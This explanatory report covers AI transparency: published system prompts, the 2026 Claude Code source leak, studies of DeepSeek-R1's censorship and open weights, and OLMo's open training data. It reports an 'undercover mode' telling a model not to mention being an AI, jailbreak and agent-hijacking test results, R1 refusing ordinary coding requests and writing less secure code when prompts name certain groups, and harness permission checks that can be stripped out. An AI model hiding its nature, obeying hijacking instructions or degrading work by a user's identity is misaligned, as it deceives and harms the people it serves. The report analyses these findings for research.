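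Occasionally the prompt explains an answer completely. Claude Opus 5 can tell users that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026, after the end of Claude's training data. According to the prompt, quoted in Willison (2026), Claude knows of the suspension "only from this notice". Researchers can also use a real prompt in experiments. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used Grok 4's published prompt, and a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview, to test a method that looks for ideological shifts in a chatbot's answers. The method appeared to work on a prompt of this length, though it was tested on only one such pair.

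The AI Futures Project makes a more general argument for publishing prompts. Training a bias into a model takes weeks or months, while anyone with access can add a sentence to the prompt in minutes, so an impulsive owner or a rogue employee will use the prompt. Publishing the prompt would expose the change. The project concedes that a patient company could train the bias in instead, so it also wants companies to publish their model specs, which set out the values that training should instil. Outsiders could then compare the model's behaviour with the spec, but they would still have to trust that the company trained the model to follow it.

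### Who publishes prompts in late 2026

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that most companies do not publish their chatbots' system prompts, and that some instruct the model to keep them secret. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, checked eight companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading chatbots. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

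xAI seems to have stopped soon afterwards. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, showed at the end of May 2026 that the last change was about six months old, and rated the maintainers as inactive. In April Willison was already calling Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July, credits Anthropic for its published prompts and lists no progress at all for xAI. It is possible that xAI has updated the repository since May, but a repository that missed half a year of changes can't tell anyone what Grok's instructions were in that time.

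Anthropic still publishes its system prompts. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, covers the website and the mobile apps but not Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. For such tools, the companies' positions are partly reversed. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's prompt but does publish the code and instructions of its coding tool Codex, and xAI has also published those of Grok Build.

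### Checking that the published text is in use

xAI updated its repository by hand. Willison proposed that it should publish each new prompt automatically when the prompt goes into use, which would prevent the ordinary lapse in which someone changes the prompt and forgets to post it. Whether this would have exposed the July instructions depends on what the system copies. A copy of the template files might well have missed them, since they came in through other code. To be sure of catching them, xAI would have had to publish the assembled text that actually reached the model, with users' messages and personal details removed. Even then, outsiders would be relying on a system that xAI controls.

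Leaked prompts offer a limited independent check on whether a company uses the prompts it publishes. Patsakis and colleagues found that for four of the five Claude models, between 76% and 94% of the five-word sequences in the official text also appear in the leaked copy. For the fifth, Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 38%. The high figures suggest that Anthropic uses what it publishes, unless whoever supplied the leaks added text from the official page. *AISPA* (2026), another study of leaked prompts, compared copies of the same prompt from several collections and found that they largely agreed, but could not confirm that they were the versions in use.

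Publishing a system prompt can make it harder to check a chatbot's real instructions by asking for them, because a chatbot with web search can find the published version and repeat that instead. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to show its system prompt. Willison first took this for secrecy, then learnt that it might be a display fault, because another user had got a prompt out of the model. But Grok 4 Heavy may have found that prompt, the one for ordinary Grok 4, by searching the web.

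The AI Futures Project would rely on the law to keep companies honest. Its forecasters argue that regulators, investors and journalists punish an outright lie more harshly than silence, and that whistleblower protection would make it risky to keep a second prompt secret. They would accept the redaction of passages that are dangerous to print, such as a list of bomb-making methods the model must not mention, if outside experts had read the passages and vouched for the redaction. The law should deter a deliberately false prompt better than it prevents a mistake like the one xAI described in July, which nobody would have known to report. To catch such a mistake, an inspector would have to compare the published text with what the operator's servers send to the model. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, signatories provide the system prompt in a report on each model,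 which gives an inspector an official text to compare but not access to the servers.

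## Claude Code: the program became public and the model did not

A published prompt leaves out the software that fills in its slots and sends the result to the model. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published that software for Claude Code, its programming assistant. Outsiders could read all of it, but they did not get the model's weights. The accident comes close to testing what source code explains on its own, and how much control a company loses when that code becomes public.

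Claude Code first came out in February 2025, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). A programmer types a request into a terminal, a window for text commands, and Claude Code reads the project's files, runs commands and changes the code. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page lists the program as closed source and able to use any Claude model. It runs on the programmer's computer and sends requests over the internet to a hosted model.

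### How the source code got out

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. The published program was minified, meaning a tool had removed the comments and shortened the names, which made the code hard for people to read. Version 2.1.88 mistakenly included a source map, a debugging file that links minified code back to the original. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the file and posted about it on X. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the source contained about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines.

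Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had leaked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the company had made a similar mistake with an early version in February 2025. She also reports that the weights did not leak. The training data and the software on Anthropic's servers did not leak either, because the archive held only the program that runs on users' computers.

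The leak is a flawed experiment because the code was never entirely secret. Anyone could already download the minified program, and InfoQ quotes a commenter who pointed out that it contained the prompts as plain text. The leak added the original names, the programmers' comments and the division into files. These made half a million lines much easier to follow, but a determined reader could have learnt a good part of it before the leak.

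### What the program does

The most thorough reading is by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*. They follow one request, "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts", through the code:

1. The harness assembles the input and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, for instance to run the test.
3. The harness checks that request against its permission rules. If no rule covers it, the harness asks the user.
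4. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
5. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns text without a tool request.

The model itself never opens a file or runs a command. Anthropic had no reason to hide this, and its *Seeing like an agent* (2026), published ten days after the leak, described Claude as acting "completely through tool calling".

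Readers could now see how the harness builds the input. It starts with the system prompt and adds the state of the project's version history, the date, descriptions of the tools, relevant memories, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, explains that the unchanging instructions come first so that Anthropic can reuse the work of processing them, which saves money. Readers could also inspect the code that fills the slots, which they couldn't do with Grok's templates, although the contents still depend on each user's files and settings.

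Users put their standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. Liu and colleagues found that the harness sends this file as an ordinary message, not as part of the system prompt, and they describe the model's compliance with it as "probabilistic rather than guaranteed". By contrast, the harness enforces permission rules in code. Suppose a programmer writes "never delete files" in CLAUDE.md and a colleague sets a rule that blocks the delete command. The rule holds whatever the model outputs, barring a bug in the check, while the instruction only makes deletion less likely. The source code explains this difference, but not why the model might follow the instruction one day and ignore it the next.

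The findings about tools also concern the product. Liu and colleagues count up to 54 built-in tools. Of these, 19 are always present, and the rest depend on settings and the type of user. The harness removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it. So if Claude Code never uses a certain tool at a company, the reason may be that the model was never offered it.

VentureBeat describes three layers of memory. A short index of pointers is always in the input, the harness fetches files on particular topics when they seem relevant, and it only searches the records of old conversations for specific words. The prompt instructs the model to treat a memory as a hint and check it against the project. When a conversation grows too long, the harness shortens it using up to five methods, such as replacing a long tool result with a reference or older messages with a summary. At least one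 of these methods leaves no sign visible to the user. The model can't use text that the harness has removed, which can explain much of its apparent forgetfulness.

Open code would probably help users when the faults are of this kind. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, another maker of coding tools, describes bugs that made some users pay for 10 to 20 times as many tokens as necessary. It cites the developer Theo Browne, who thought outsiders would have found the bugs easily if Anthropic had kept the code on GitHub.

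### Unannounced features and undisclosed behaviour

Much of the press coverage was about features that Anthropic had built but not released. One, KAIROS, would keep Claude Code running in the background and regularly prompt it to check whether anything is worth doing. Others included a voice interface and a virtual pet. *Inside Claude Code* notes that switches in the published version turned these features off. Their code reveals Anthropic's plans, but since it does not run, it does not explain how the product or the model behaves.

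The leak revealed details about the product, including some code that appeared to be in use but that users had not heard about. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the program scans messages for insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and apparently logs that the user was unhappy. It finds them with a fixed list of word patterns and no language model. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that the result does not affect the model's responses. In *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati found more than 120 companies named in the code. Being named there can affect how neatly the output of a company's tools appears on the screen.

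"Undercover mode" affects the model's behaviour more directly. When Claude Code contributes to a public software project, this part of the harness can add instructions to leave out Anthropic's internal names and any mention of being an AI. Readers disagreed about how bad this was. One, whom Kilo quotes, thought the file was mostly about protecting project names. Kim agreed that hiding codenames was reasonable but objected that "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing". The instructions explain why a contribution carries no AI label, just as Grok's prompt explained some of its replies, and they show that Anthropic chose the omission. Engineer's Codex adds that nobody can force the mode off, so it was hardly an oversight.

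According to VentureBeat, one programmer's comment gave a false-claims rate of 29–30% for the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara, compared with 16.7% for the fourth. *Inside Claude Code* infers that Anthropic had tuned the newer version to jump to conclusions. The comment doesn't support that inference, because a change in the training data or in the raters' feedback could have produced the same figures by accident.

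### Why the model picks one action over another

In the failing-test example, the model might begin by running the test or by reading the file that contains it, and the harness would allow either, subject to permission. The harness's prompts and checks can favour some steps, but how far the model follows a prompt depends on the weights. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate from other readers of the code that only about 1.6% of it is decision logic for the AI. That figure is rough, but the harness clearly leaves most such choices to the model.

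Claude Code can also run models other than Claude. *Build-and-Find* (2026), which tests how well AI agents handle each other's code, used it to run MiMo, another developer's model, because MiMo had no suitable harness of its own. The paper cautions that the results measured MiMo and the harness together. A reader who knew the source code perfectly would still need to find out which model was in use.

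*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of about 100 lines and a reported score of at least 74% on a standard set of real programming problems, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code. The tests used different models at different dates, so the scores can't be used to rank the harnesses, but the result suggests that much of the skill comes from the model. The additional code in a large harness mostly serves safety, error recovery, cost and convenience, though it can still affect results. In one experiment cited in the paper, changing an agent's tools and memory improved its performance, while changing the system prompt alone did not.

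The leaked source soon went out of date, even as an account of the product. In July Barbaste and colleagues were still working from the March code, though Anthropic had by then reached version 2.1.206. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic added invisible markers to requests from users who connected through certain Chinese intermediaries or rival laboratories. The release notes did not mention them. *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) recounts how outsiders found the markers by examining later versions, including 2.1.193. PC Format's *Anthropic potajemnie śledził część użytkowników Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the markers were an experiment against abuse and withdrew them.

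In November developers complained that Claude Code had been passing their e-mail addresses to websites during searches. Lazzaroni (2026) writes in *Claude Code : Anthropic reconnaît avoir fait fuiter les adresses e-mail* that they had found the traces in their own session histories, and that the earliest reports dated from April. Anthropic apologised and issued a first fix. In this case, records of what the program had done were more useful than a months-old copy of its source code.

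### Copies that Anthropic could not recall

Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 from npm, but people had copied the source to GitHub within hours. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks (linked copies of a repository) by the time of the removal, and Kilo reports 82,000 for the main copy before Anthropic's legal notices took effect. Those counts are hard to reconcile with the roughly 8,100 repositories that GitHub later disabled.

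The notices relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law under which a website removes material when a copyright holder complains, without waiting for a court. They affected many people who had done nothing wrong, because GitHub also disabled legitimate forks of Anthropic's official public repository for Claude Code, which does not contain the source. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Browne lost a fork containing only his own edit to a different file. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 forks, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, and GitHub could restore the others.

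Rewrites were harder to remove. The Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rebuild the core of the program in Python overnight. The result, Claw Code, received about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub within days and was still online at the end of April. Its makers say it contains none of Anthropic's code. Traditionally, a company that wanted to copy a program's functions lawfully had one team describe the program and a separate team write a new one from the description. Jenkins doubts that an overnight AI rewrite meets that standard, but no court has ruled on this. She also questions whether Anthropic holds copyright in the original, since Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own source.

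Another user posted an altered copy, without the usage reporting and safety checks, to a decentralised network where no single host can delete it. *Claude Code’s Accidental Source Leak Shows How Fast Attackers Exploit Curiosity*, by the security firm WatchGuard, calls takedowns "largely symbolic" after the first wave of copying. That is right about the design but seems a little strong for the exact source, because the notices did make it harder to find.

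The clearest harm came from fake copies of the leak, which exploited public curiosity and did not require the real source code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes how criminals adapted an existing campaign and, within 24 hours, were offering "leaked Claude Code" on GitHub that installed a program for stealing information. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reports that one such link appeared near the top of Google's results until it was removed.

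### What Anthropic still controlled

A copy of Claude Code can't answer anything until someone connects it to a model. To reach Claude, users need an account or another route that Anthropic permits, so Anthropic kept the controls that come with hosting the model. Ten days before the leak, it had used its control over access against OpenCode, a competing harness. Kim (2026) recounts in *The Claude Code Source Leak* that Anthropic's legal threats made OpenCode remove its built-in Claude log-in, because outside tools were getting the Opus model at subscription prices. If Claude's weights had leaked, as those of Meta's LLaMA did, people could have run the model without an account.

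Anthropic did lose control of some safeguards. The permission checks run on the user's computer, and anyone who alters a copy of the harness can delete them. These checks exist largely to keep the assistant from damaging the user's files or leaking data, so a person who removes them takes on much of the risk. Trained refusals stay in the hosted model. Nolan reports a security researcher's more general worry that attackers could study the published code for weaknesses in the safeguards. In late April an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed the leak as a hazard and found no sign of actual harm from the AI system (OECD, *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities*, 2026).

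OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral AI have taken the same risk on purpose by developing coding harnesses in public, so Barbaste and colleagues could study them without a leak. Google has since moved to a closed successor.

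## DeepSeek-R1: what outsiders learned from the weights

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that came close to the best American models of the time in mathematics and programming. Anyone with enough hardware could run R1 without going through the company. This was roughly the reverse of the Claude Code leak, which gave outsiders a program without its model. Because the weights hold what a model has learnt, they should explain more than Grok's prompts or Claude Code's source code could.

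R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. Much of the outside research on its behaviour concerns Chinese politics, on which R1 often gives the official line or no answer.

### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

DeepSeek released R1's 671 billion weights under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, including modification and resale. It also released code for running the model, six smaller models, and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that describes the training in some detail. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave DeepSeek no credit in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* for training code, outside access to the training data, or a description that would let others recreate the data. The last criterion comes from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, so R1 does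 not meet that definition, though people routinely call it open source.

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied how members of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, view open model releases. Some insisted that a model without its data and code is not open source, because nobody can rebuild it. Others valued any release they could use.

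The missing data matter to anyone who wants to know why R1 avoids a topic. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under "predefined safety guidelines", and used them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In the last stage of training, R1 wrote a group of answers to each question, and the training algorithm computed an "advantage" for each answer:

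Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose R1 writes 16 answers about Taiwan, and the reward model gives 1 to the four that repeat Beijing's position and 0 to the other twelve. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the four answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the rest get −0.58. After enough rounds, R1 would nearly always repeat Beijing's position.

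The formula is public, but the guidelines and the labelled answers are not, so nobody outside DeepSeek can check whether answers about Taiwan were labelled this way.

### Telling the service from the model

On DeepSeek's own service, an answer from R1 may be missing because of the model's training or because the service filtered it out. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the service checks each user message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, with a review prompt containing eleven standards. One of them requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The service can then retract the exchange. The paper includes the review prompt but not the keywords.

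Chinese law gives DeepSeek a reason to restrict what its models say. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering such a service to the public.

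Someone using DeepSeek's website sees only that an answer is missing. A researcher who downloads the weights can run R1 without the keyword list or the reviewer and put the same question to both versions:

| DeepSeek's service | Downloaded copy | Most likely source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the answer | Answers | The service's filter or instructions |
| Withholds the answer | Withholds the answer | The weights, perhaps with the filter as well |
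| Answers | Withholds the answer | A different version or setting, or chance |

The comparison works only if the prompt and settings match, and the researcher must repeat each question because the program samples its words at random. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues report in *R1dacted* (2025) that R1's political censorship persists in privately run copies. To their knowledge, R1 was the first model with this kind of censorship in its published weights, as earlier reports concerned chatbots on the web.

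It is much harder to tell from outside whether a filter or the training removed words from an answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning traces and final answers that R1 gave through DeepSeek's API, the connection the company offers to programmers. For the 99 topics with the most censored articles, the trace nearly always contained more of the question's keywords than the answer did. The paper suggests "internal filtering mechanisms or alignment constraints" as the cause, without determining which. This is the normal situation for models with unpublished weights, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between filtering and training "empirically opaque".

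Running the full R1 requires expensive hardware. Even at one byte per weight, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Many people who say they run R1 at home are in fact running one of six smaller models. DeepSeek made these by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and they behave quite differently from R1 on political questions.

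### How often R1 censors

Naseh and colleagues built the largest set of test questions. They took their topics from an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, then collected questions on those topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as harmful, and kept the 10,030 remaining questions that R1 censored. R1 skipped its reasoning on all of them, giving a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refusing in the rest.

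The researchers chose these questions because R1 censors them in English, so the total does not measure how often it censors. A better measure comes from a second test, in which they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of 1958. When they translated the original questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

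They put the same 10,030 questions to DeepSeek's other models. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1, censored 13.4%, and none of the six distilled models censored more than 0.3%. The questions were chosen because R1 censors them, which exaggerates the gap between R1 and any other model. Still, the distilled models censored so little that few of the examples DeepSeek trained them on can have contained this behaviour.

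In a further experiment, the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples and trained a small Qwen model on it. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. It also began to censor other Chinese topics that the examples did not mention. A maker could therefore instil censorship with very little data, and might spread it further than intended.

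Pan and Xu found a lower rate for DeepSeek with a different method. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36%, compared with 60% for BaiChuan, 32% for Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM, three other Chinese models. GPT-4o refused none, and no model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. Pan and Xu counted only refusals, whereas most of what Naseh and colleagues call censorship consists of stock answers. Pan and Xu also included 30 questions on less sensitive topics among the 145.

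In a separate measure of false answers, about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

These rates do not show that the government caused the refusals. Chinese models might refuse more because they were trained on Chinese text, from which decades of censorship have already removed material. Pan and Xu reasoned that each model should then refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was small compared with the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also shrank on less sensitive topics, which is evidence against the explanation that Chinese models generally lack skill or data. Pan and Xu think regulation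 is probably an important factor, but say that an observational study cannot establish this.

Political refusals also occur in American models. When Naseh and colleagues first tried an older set of 1,156 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused around 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refuse political content with negligible malicious intent. A high refusal rate on political questions therefore means little without other models' results on the same questions.

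### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike looked for an effect that a user would be less likely to notice. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether irrelevant details about a client affect the security of the code R1 writes. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the client, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent each combination five times. They ran the full model from its weights, so DeepSeek's filter could not affect the results. Another language model graded the code for security, and in a sample of 85 programs it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

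CrowdStrike found serious vulnerabilities in 19% of R1's programs when the prompt didn't say who the code was for, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 250 programs for each description. For the Tibet description, 68 were vulnerable, when about 48 would be expected. If the 250 programs were independent, chance would typically move the rate by around 2.5 points, and a difference of 8.2 points would be hard to attribute to luck. But the programs came from only 50 tasks, so they were not fully independent, and among 121 descriptions a few will differ noticeably from the baseline by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several differences were statistically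 significant but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The effect is probably real, but someone should use the public weights to repeat the test, choosing the suspected trigger words in advance.

The cause is less certain. CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow the party's values also taught it to associate these words with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for particular groups.

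The association could also have come from ordinary web text, without any decision by DeepSeek. A study in *Nature* found more than three million Chinese-language documents linked to state propaganda in CulturaX, a public training dataset (reported in Fortune, 2026). Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, so American companies' training data evidently contained this material too.

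CrowdStrike's explanation fits rather poorly with the distilled model that DeepSeek built on Llama 70B. The company found similar effects on that model's code, often stronger ones, yet the model censored only 0.15% of Naseh and colleagues' political questions. The cause of its worse code does not seem to depend on a habit of political refusal, although both could still have come from R1's answers.

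R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some reasoning traces, R1 described the group as sensitive, focused on the technical request, and wrote a detailed plan, sometimes with code, but then answered that it could not assist. CrowdStrike concludes that the refusal must come from the weights, which seems right because there was no filter to add it. But the trace explains the refusal poorly, since anyone who read only the trace would have expected R1 to help.

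### The American government's tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a broader comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) covers R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, and reported three results on security and politics:

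- When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around trained refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

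The underlying rates are lower than the multiple suggests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one dataset, V3.1 agreed with misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

CAISI has a political interest. President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered the tests, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". Other researchers can use the same DeepSeek weights to check CAISI's results on public benchmarks, but they cannot check its results on the private benchmarks it built with its partners.

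The findings also don't apply to every Chinese model. CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST describes as about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. In 2026, NIST reported that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, appeared potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the others CAISI had tested.

### Looking inside the model

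All these studies measure what R1 writes, whereas white-box studies examine the computation that produces it. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, from the text so far, and anyone with the weights can record them.

A researcher might record the model's activations for programming requests that mention Tibet, and for otherwise identical requests that mention Canada. The average difference between the two sets is called a direction, a pattern whose strength varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers can also train a separate program to find recurring patterns, called features, and label each one by reading the texts in which it appears.

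A pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so the researcher has to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes too. They could add the Tibet direction to the activations while the model handles a request that doesn't mention Tibet. If the code became less secure, the pattern would be at least part of the cause, and if nothing changed, it might be a by-product. Researchers could test CrowdStrike's explanation this way, but CrowdStrike examined only prompts, traces and code.

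*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a simple intervention on the 70-billion-weight distilled version of R1. When this model refuses, it usually closes its reasoning trace immediately after opening it. The obvious guess is that skipping the reasoning causes the refusal.

The researchers first measured how often refusals and skipped reasoning occurred together in 300 responses, split evenly between refusals and answers. The model skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with skipped reasoning were refusals. This means the model also skipped its reasoning in about 64% of the answers.

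Then they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 queries, and it refused three. Skipping the reasoning is therefore not enough to produce a refusal, although the model had skipped it in nearly all of its earlier refusals.

The researchers found that the model's score for "Sorry", a common first word in its refusals, was higher relative to its score for "Okay" when the model had skipped its reasoning. This shift towards refusing is compatible with only three refusals, because in the forced test the program always picked the word with the highest score. For example, if "Sorry" starts 4 points behind "Okay" and skipping the reasoning cuts the gap to 1, the odds of "Sorry" against "Okay" rise from 1:55 to about 1:3 by the softmax formula, but the program still picks "Okay" every time.

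Skipping its reasoning seems to make this model more likely to refuse, but is not enough to cause a refusal on its own. The model did not refuse in 97 of the 100 cases where it was forced to skip reasoning, and the experiment does not identify what else a refusal requires. DeepSeek built this version of R1 on Llama, so some of its refusals may come from Meta's training.

This example uses only the model's final scores, a shallow form of white-box study. Deeper methods exist, but the International AI Safety Report did not treat them as established in early 2026. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit R1's release with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. They also argue that the field needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

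Critics of open weights as a form of transparency are right that R1's 671 billion numbers don't explain its behaviour. No one can read them and follow a rule from the user's sentence to the reply, as readers could with ELIZA. But researchers can use the weights for experiments. They can change one thing inside the model, hold everything else fixed and see what happens, which is a far better test of cause than comparing answers.

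### Testing a model without its weights

Researchers can learn a lot about a hosted model too. Pan and Xu measured GPT-4o's refusals without its weights, and most of what outsiders know about R1 also comes from asking it questions and counting the answers. DeepSeek's API even provided R1's reasoning traces.

The operator decides what the tester can reach. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses to unsafe requests as OpenAI's o3-mini. But a safeguard on OpenAI's side rejected 44.8% of the requests, apparently before they reached o3-mini. The result is therefore a fair measure of what a user of OpenAI's service would have received, but it does not show how o3-mini itself would have answered the rejected requests. Only OpenAI could have switched the safeguard off to find out.

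An operator can also change or retire a hosted model between one study and the next, as xAI did with Grok 3. DeepSeek has released newer models too, and by 2026 CAISI was testing its V4. But R1's weights are still available, so anyone who doubts the Tibet result can send the same 30,250 prompts to the same model.

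## OLMo: publishing the training data as well

Outsiders could use R1's weights to show that the model avoids a topic, but they could not look up the labelled answers that may have taught it to. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes the training data for each of its OLMo language models, including this kind of material. It also publishes the weights, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

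The latest full-size version is Olmo 3.1 (Ai2 dropped the extra capitals in version 3). According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, Olmo 3.1 came out on 12 December 2025, three weeks after Olmo 3, as two models with 32 billion weights each. One writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the other is for ordinary chat. Ai2's later language models have been smaller. In March Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid, with 7 billion weights, and on 30 November it released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes them as base models for research, so they continue text but are not finished chatbots.

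*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 6 trillion tokens of pre-training text and the pool of 9 trillion from which Ai2 selected them, so outsiders can see some of what it left out. The middle stage, mid-training, used 100 billion tokens, emphasising mathematics, code and general knowledge. The post-training collection, Dolci, holds the sample conversations and the preferred and rejected answers that shaped the chatbot's behaviour.

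### From an answer to the training text

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so the data explain little until someone can search them. In April 2025 Ai2 added a tool called OLMoTrace to its public chat site. A user who has received an answer can click a button and see which passages also occur word for word in the training data, and in which documents. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

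1. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that occurs verbatim in the training data. A stretch must consist of whole words, stay within one sentence and not be part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance. Their number is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens.
3. For each stretch, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
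4. It merges overlapping stretches, and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the answer together, and gives the best matches the strongest colour.

In the second step, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in a stretch:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the training text. Four common words that each make up 1% of the text give a P of one in 100 million. A two-word name whose words each make up a millionth of the text gives one in a trillion, so the tool ranks the name higher even though it is shorter. The developers first tried keeping the longest stretches, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

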